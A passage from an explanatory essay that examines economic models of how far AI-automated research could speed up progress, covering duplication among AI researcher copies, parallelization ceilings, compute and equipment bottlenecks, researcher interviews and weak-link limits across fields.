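MacAskill and Moorhouse use this result to argue that λ should be closer to 1 for AI, because additional AI researchers would be no less able than existing ones. They attribute about half of the apparent duplication penalty to a fall in ability. But Ekerdt and Wu distinguish the two effects. Duplication depends on the number of researchers, while the fall in ability depends on their share of the workforce and stops when that share stops rising. Ekerdt and Wu's correction therefore lowers the estimate of β without changing λ.

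The correction still implies faster progress from AI. Ekerdt and Wu find that it multiplies long-run growth in the standard models by 1.85. If we divide β by the same factor, it falls from 2.4 to 1.3, and fivefold yearly growth in effort gives about 480 years of normal progress in a decade instead of 280. The shape of the curve affects the forecast far more than the correction does. With the logarithm, the same change only raises the forecast from 38 years to 47.

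### Estimates from software

The most relevant estimates for AI research come from other kinds of software. Erdil and colleagues measure the returns to research effort, which Forethought calls *r* and which equals λ ÷ β in the formula. MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents give an *r* of 0.31 for the whole economy. The returns in software appear to be much higher, but they are very uncertain.

| Field | 90% interval for the returns to research effort |
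|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the interval for logic problems lies entirely above 1. Above that level, progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips once AI does all the research. The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program, for which Erdil and colleagues estimate 0.825. They warn that the simplest method, dividing the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of research effort, overestimates the value for chess, probably by a wide margin.

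Even an exact value for the returns would not determine the duplication penalty, because the returns are the ratio of λ to β. A value of 0.825 fits a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.91, but also a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.48. If a company suddenly had ten times as many AI researchers, its software would improve 5.6 times as fast in the first case and 2.5 times as fast in the second.

### A limit on how many can work at once

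Both the power law and the logarithm imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot be right. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do it in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over, and each round has to wait for the one before.

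Trammell therefore proposes that the scarcer of two inputs, researchers and "parallelization technology", limits effective research effort. By parallelization technology he means the means of dividing work among researchers, coordinating it and combining the results. One example would be an accurate simulation of the factory, which engineers could use to test many changes at once. Another is software that lets a team of AI agents share a project. Existing tools limit how much research effort can be useful at any moment, but better tools can raise that limit.

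What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as effective research inputs, it makes no difference, and the conventional models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, though less quickly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make technology grow faster, but that growth does not keep accelerating.

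We can gauge the size of the effect by adding a ceiling to MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula. In the table, AI effort grows fivefold a year, but any effort above the ceiling is wasted. The ceilings are invented, because nobody knows the real one.

| Ceiling at the start, compared with today's effort | Growth of the ceiling per year | Years of normal progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 280 |
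| 100 times | 50% | 140 |
| 100 times | 0% | 70 |
| 10 times | 0% | 30 |

A ceiling on research effort of a hundred times today's level would rule out a century of progress in a decade unless the ceiling also rose. Effort would reach it within three years. Even a fixed ceiling of ten times today's effort would leave progress three times as fast as normal.

Trammell thinks the ceiling has usually risen fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the main constraint. If so, past growth contains almost no information about the ceiling, because research effort rarely reached it. AI forecasts based on that growth assume that the ceiling will keep rising fast enough. Trammell says that the models used by economists and AI forecasters have left out parallelization technology.

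The omission matters most for predictions of a singularity, the point at which growth in a model becomes infinite. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model how progress in one sector helps research in others. In one of their simulations, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that, in models that advance in separate steps, a singularity requires the steps to shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in Forethought's example of the artificial researcher. The combined gains from those steps must also grow without limit. If no step could take less than a week, there would be no singularity, however much each step achieved.

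Real research would stop short of infinity for many reasons, so the more practical question is when the steps stop getting shorter. Trammell sees two limits in AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations that must be done in order, and only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten them. Second, researchers must avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next.

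### Would copies duplicate more or less than people?

If the AI researchers are copies of one model, they will tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him.

A standard statistical formula shows how severe this can be. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ (rho), averaging the judgements of *n* copies is only as accurate as averaging *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are as accurate as 9.9 independent judges, and a million copies are as accurate as 10.

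This applies when all the copies answer the same question, such as which line of research is most promising, but not when they divide up a task. A thousand copies can each test a different compound or look for errors in a different part of a program, and the results add up even if the copies think identically. Correlated errors should therefore do the most harm in choosing research directions, where current agents are already weak.

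Developers could also make the copies less alike. Trammell says a team of AI researchers is currently much less varied than a human one, but he expects that different training could eventually make it more varied, since neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. Mixing models from several companies may not solve the problem. When Kirgis and colleagues gave one of their research questions to another company's model, it failed in much the same ways.

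AI researchers should have a clear advantage over humans in coordination. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues already know, and copies can share code and experimental records without years of training. Much of the duplication among human researchers comes from rivalry, because scientists and companies often keep results secret until they publish or patent them. Copies working for the same company don't have this reason for secrecy, and Trammell points out that they will presumably not leave to found a competitor. But several AI companies may each have their own AI researchers, and these companies would still duplicate each other's work.

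The fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe should not affect copies of an AI model, because every copy is equally able. A laboratory that doubles its human staff, by contrast, must usually hire people it previously turned down.

Less duplication would let AI researchers cover more of the available projects, but it would not by itself create more projects. In *Coordination frictions and economic growth*, Gabrovski (2022) studies an economy in which firms choose among a limited number of innovation projects without knowing what other firms have chosen, so some promising projects attract several firms and others attract none. For illustration, suppose 55 researchers each choose one of 100 worthwhile projects at random. Together they would cover about 42 projects. From there, 1% more researchers would cover about 0.75% more projects, which matches the slope that MacAskill and Moorhouse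 assume.

With 20 times as many researchers, all 100 projects would be covered, but that is only 2.4 times as many as before, whereas under the power law progress would be 9.5 times as fast. With perfect coordination, just 100 researchers could cover every project, and the other 1,000 would still have nothing to do. Trammell similarly expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large, one-time rise in the number who can usefully work together, after which further increases would again depend on better tools. Discoveries also open up new projects, but how many a million AI researchers could find is unknown.

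Trammell proposes an experiment that could replace some of this guesswork. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They could see at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or become too hard to coordinate. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size can be raised.

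If the experiment gives every group the same amount of time, a larger group will get further and so run into harder improvements sooner, which would make duplication look worse than it is. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same result would avoid this. NanoGPT may also be a poor choice for now, because people have already improved it so much that the best agent in METR's tests gained only about 1.5%. A thousand agents might stall at the same point because none of them could find the next improvement, so a program with more room for easy gains would be a better test of how well they work in parallel.

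## Experiments, computing power and other inputs that labour cannot replace

When a university hires a chemist, it also has to provide a bench, instruments and money for materials. The number of researchers and the amount of equipment have therefore tended to grow together. In recent years research spending has grown slightly faster than the number of researchers. AI labour could change this, because a company can run another million AI researchers without building laboratories for them.

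Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as part of research effort, so the formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse took from them describes what happens when labour and equipment grow together. AI would multiply the labour but might leave the equipment almost unchanged, and existing estimates of how progress responds to research effort don't cover that case.

### Two ways to combine labour and equipment

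Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, according to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The calculations below round labour's share to 70%, leaving 30% for physical inputs such as instruments, materials, buildings and computing power for experiments.

The simplest assumption is that labour and physical inputs keep these shares of spending even when their prices change. If *L* is the amount of labour and *K* the amount of physical inputs, both as multiples of today's, then

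effective research input = *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

With the duplication penalty that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, tenfold progress needs 21.5 times as much effective input. If physical inputs stay fixed, labour has to increase by a factor of 21.5^(1 ÷ 0.7), or about 80. That is 3.7 times as much labour as would be needed if labour were the only input.

The extra labour needed to make up for a lack of new equipment grows with the required increase in research effort. To allow for physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise that required increase from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. With fixed shares and no additional equipment, labour would have to rise about 19,000-fold to reach the higher figure. AI effort rises ten-million-fold in their conservative scenario, so this requirement alone would not overturn their conclusion.

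Fixed shares imply that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, which is doubtful. A thousand biologists with one microscope can plan its use very carefully, but they will soon run out of useful things to do while they wait for it. The general formula allows for this through the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

effective research input = [0.7 × *L*^((σ − 1) ÷ σ) + 0.3 × *K*^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)]^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

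With an elasticity of 1, the shares are fixed, as before. At 0.5, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ *L* + 0.3 ÷ *K*). As labour grows without limit, 0.7 ÷ *L* approaches zero and effective input approaches *K* ÷ 0.3. With today's equipment, that limit is 3.3 times the present level, which would make progress about 2.5 times as fast.

The middle columns of the table show effective research input relative to today if physical inputs stay fixed. The last column puts the result into MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for progress, assuming AI labour grows fivefold a year and physical inputs grow 4% a year.

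| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 10 million times | Years of normal progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 4.1 | 20 | 36 | 50 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 130 | 79,000 | 170 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 500 | 4.9 million | 260 |

At any elasticity below 1, adding more AI workers of the same kind can raise effective input only up to a fixed limit. If the elasticity is 0.5, ten times the labour already brings most of the possible gain, so overestimating the number of AI workers a thousandfold causes hardly any error in the forecast rate of progress. But with 1,000 times the labour, effective input is 38 times higher at an elasticity of 1 than at 0.5.

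The elasticity may also depend on how long researchers have to adapt. In a month, they have to work with the experiments already planned. Over several years, they can invent cheaper methods or choose problems that need less equipment, so substitution should become easier.

### What AI companies bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024, when people still did nearly all the research. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but the years they list add up to only 25.

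Computing became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' wages. If computing power can easily replace researchers, companies should have bought far more of it per employee. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

In their first specification, Whitfill and Wu compare computing power with the number of employees. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour could replace computing power quite easily and there would be no ceiling.

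In the second specification, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead. The benefits of some algorithms only appear in large models, so useful experiments have to grow along with the models a company trains. They therefore divide a company's research computing by the computing it uses to train its models, to get the number of near-full-scale experiments it could run. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

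Both specifications start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, but they use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell. Companies bought so much more of it that their spending on it rose relative to wages, as happens when one input can replace another. The other uses the price of a full-scale experiment, which rose because models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies that spend a larger share on something as its price rises probably can't do without it.

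The second specification seems closer to how AI research works, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant. It also puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the equation, so its close fit (it explains 98% of the variation) is not evidence that it is accurate. Both specifications use headcounts that include sales and office staff, and wages taken partly from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which specification is right.

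The need for large experiments is one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is below 1, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires each improvement in software to make the next one easier. But if improvements did get easier in this way, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which they find implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the outcome depends on the returns to research, as in Forethought's earlier analysis. Even with an elasticity below 1, progress could speed up several-fold before it reached the ceiling set by the fixed stock of chips.

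### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee at their company was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would supply 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

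| Researcher | How long AI progress would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in less than 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises the answers as ranging from 2 to 20 times. Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power.

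Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, 900 times the labour would make progress about 160 times as fast if nothing else were in short supply. The logarithmic version gives about six times, well within the range of the interviewees' answers. If 70% of the input is labour, speed-ups of 2 to 20 times correspond to elasticities between roughly 0.4 and 0.9. The answers are only guesses by five people, whom the interviewers found through their own professional contacts and who probably expect faster progress than most. Some answers cover decades of progress, so they may reflect the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as well as the shortage of computing power.

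The researchers disagreed most about whether better thinking could get more out of each experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to, because a company short of equipment could devote the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to choosing and analysing its experiments. One interviewee thought even near-perfect choices would be only slightly better than those of competent researchers, partly because results are noisy. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI might find more of them. Estimates of how much faster the experimental part of a project would go with better design ranged from 10% to five times.

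Running more experiments at small scale could also save computing power. One interviewee thought this would speed up experiments by 5%, another by ten times. Small experiments are already common, and the time needed to write the code often limits them, so abundant AI labour should help. But some methods only work in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-2.

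Results from 2026 give limited support to the hope that AI will choose experiments better. Anthropic's best model usually improved on a researcher's choice of next step when that choice was bad, but seldom when it was good, though Claude itself was the judge. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested chose their experiments poorly. A more capable model might choose better.

Some work needs few experiments. The researchers mentioned writing better instructions for models, building tools around them and fine-tuning them for particular tasks, which takes only a small part of a company's computing power. AI labour could also write better training data. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay that criticises the *AI 2027* scenario, agrees that data are central but doubts that AI can easily optimise them. In its example, developers made a small synthetic dataset to teach a model to follow instructions,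 and the data unexpectedly also improved the model's mathematics.

Forethought's simulations of a software intelligence explosion give results close to the interviewees' range. If the stock of chips stays constant, Forethought does not expect AI progress to average 30 times its current pace over a year without a major change in methods.

### Spending the payroll on equipment

The calculations so far have kept the amount of equipment fixed or let it grow slowly. But a laboratory that no longer has to pay researchers could spend their salaries on instruments. Amodei, who expects intelligence to become plentiful, has proposed asking what other inputs would then limit progress. He calls this studying the "marginal returns to intelligence". Benjamin Jones has modelled this with a laboratory that can divide a fixed budget as it likes.

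Research in Jones's model consists of many tasks. People do some of them, and machines, including microscopes as well as computers, do the rest. How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much a weakness in one task holds back the others. Jones mostly uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks.

If machines account for a third of spending and suddenly become infinitely productive, progress per dollar becomes only 2.25 times as fast, even after money moves to the tasks that people still do. If AI performs half of the machine tasks and only that half becomes infinitely productive, progress per dollar becomes 1.44 times as fast.

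The results change once AI takes over human tasks. The middle column below gives Jones's upper limits, which assume that all machines, including telescopes and centrifuges, become infinitely productive. The last column applies his model to the case where AI does its tasks at no cost but other equipment stays the same.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if all machines become infinitely productive | Speed-up if other equipment stays the same |
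|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 6.3 times |
| 100% | no limit | 9 times |

Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If people still have to do more than about half of their current tasks, even infinitely capable machines cannot speed up progress tenfold. The last column shows that automating every human task would also fall just short of a tenfold speedup, unless the equipment improved too.

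The same reasoning raises the earlier ceiling of 3.3 to about 11. If labour became free and laboratories spent their entire payroll on equipment, they could buy 3.3 times as much, and effective research input would rise by up to 3.3 × 3.3, or about 11 times. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that abundant AI labour would create strong incentives to invest in equipment. A single laboratory could triple its equipment quickly, but the world's laboratories could not all do so until manufacturers had built more factories.

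Some evidence supports the elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found a typical value of about that size across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. However, they estimated how different people's contributions combine, and people and equipment may combine differently. Jones also points out that inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Future AI might make those decisions too, so the example is better evidence about tools that do one task than about AI that does most tasks.

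### Mathematics and drug trials

These limits differ greatly between fields. A mathematician needs little equipment, and a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a suitable form. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling would be 100 times today's effective input if physical inputs made up 1% of mathematical research, and 1.4 times today's if they made up 70% of research in some experimental field. Benjamin Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up mathematics and software design enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly.

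Drug trials are slow because doctors have to give a drug to patients and wait to see what happens. Suppose a hypothetical drug takes four years to design and six to test. If AI reduced the design time to zero, the drug would still take six years, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast.

But AI could increase the number of new drugs per year even if each trial took as long as before. For example, if AI chose candidates well enough to raise the share that work from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many useful drugs. Researchers could also run more trials at once if they had enough patients and money. Long trials slow research most when researchers need the result of one to design the next.

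Simulation could replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this for fields including materials science, synthetic biology and the study of how the body absorbs drugs. AlphaFold has replaced the experiments once needed to determine many protein structures, though Benjamin Jones argues that on its own it does not speed up drug design much overall. To simulate a drug's effect on a patient, researchers would need to know far more about the body than the shapes of its proteins, and to check the simulation against real patients before trusting it.

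AI labour could also get more out of old data. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and the system used them to make new predictions. This worked because the data were plentiful, reliable and in a standard form. In many other fields, the records are scattered and come from experiments that nobody designed to be combined. AI labour could do much of the tedious work of sorting these records, but it could not recover measurements that were never made.

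Where experiments are still needed, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to direct human technicians at first and robots later. One researcher interviewed by Forethought thought the best use of abundant AI labour would be to design laboratories that return physical results much faster, and that these might look quite unlike laboratories built for people. Even a fully automated laboratory would have to wait for cells to grow. Robotics also needs data from the physical world, which the same researcher called a severe limit on the field. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but said the robots were improving rapidly. Their case for automated laboratories therefore rests mostly on expected progress in robotics.

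### When some fields speed up and others do not

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. Benjamin Jones disagrees because the economy has its own bottlenecks. Cheap software is of limited use to a hospital that lacks nurses, for example. As software gets cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to whatever has not improved.

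A hypothetical example shows that each side is partly right. Suppose half of the economy's technologies start improving by 25% a year while the other half continue at the normal 1.25%. Overall productivity would grow by about 12% in the first year, close to the average of the two rates. If spending stayed equally divided between the halves, the decade would bring about 95 years of normal progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, the decade would bring 57 years of progress if workers and capital stayed where they were, and 73 if they moved to the slower half. The bottleneck therefore reduces the gain by a quarter to two fifths in the first decade, and by more later on.

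Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study these limits for the American economy. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at everything the software industry does, about 2% of the economy, total output would rise by less than 2%. If it became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by 18%. These figures leave out any new technologies AI might invent.

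Over longer periods, new machines can take over the weak links one after another. In a preliminary estimate, Jones and Tonetti find that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. The estimate depends heavily on how fast automation happened, which they measured by asking ChatGPT. If automation was really half as fast, the minimum gap between machines' and people's yearly rates of improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and most of the result disappears.

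They then simulate a future in which automation also speeds up research. If automation continues as it has in business generally, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth speeds up until income becomes infinite in about 2060, but only because machines eventually take over every task.
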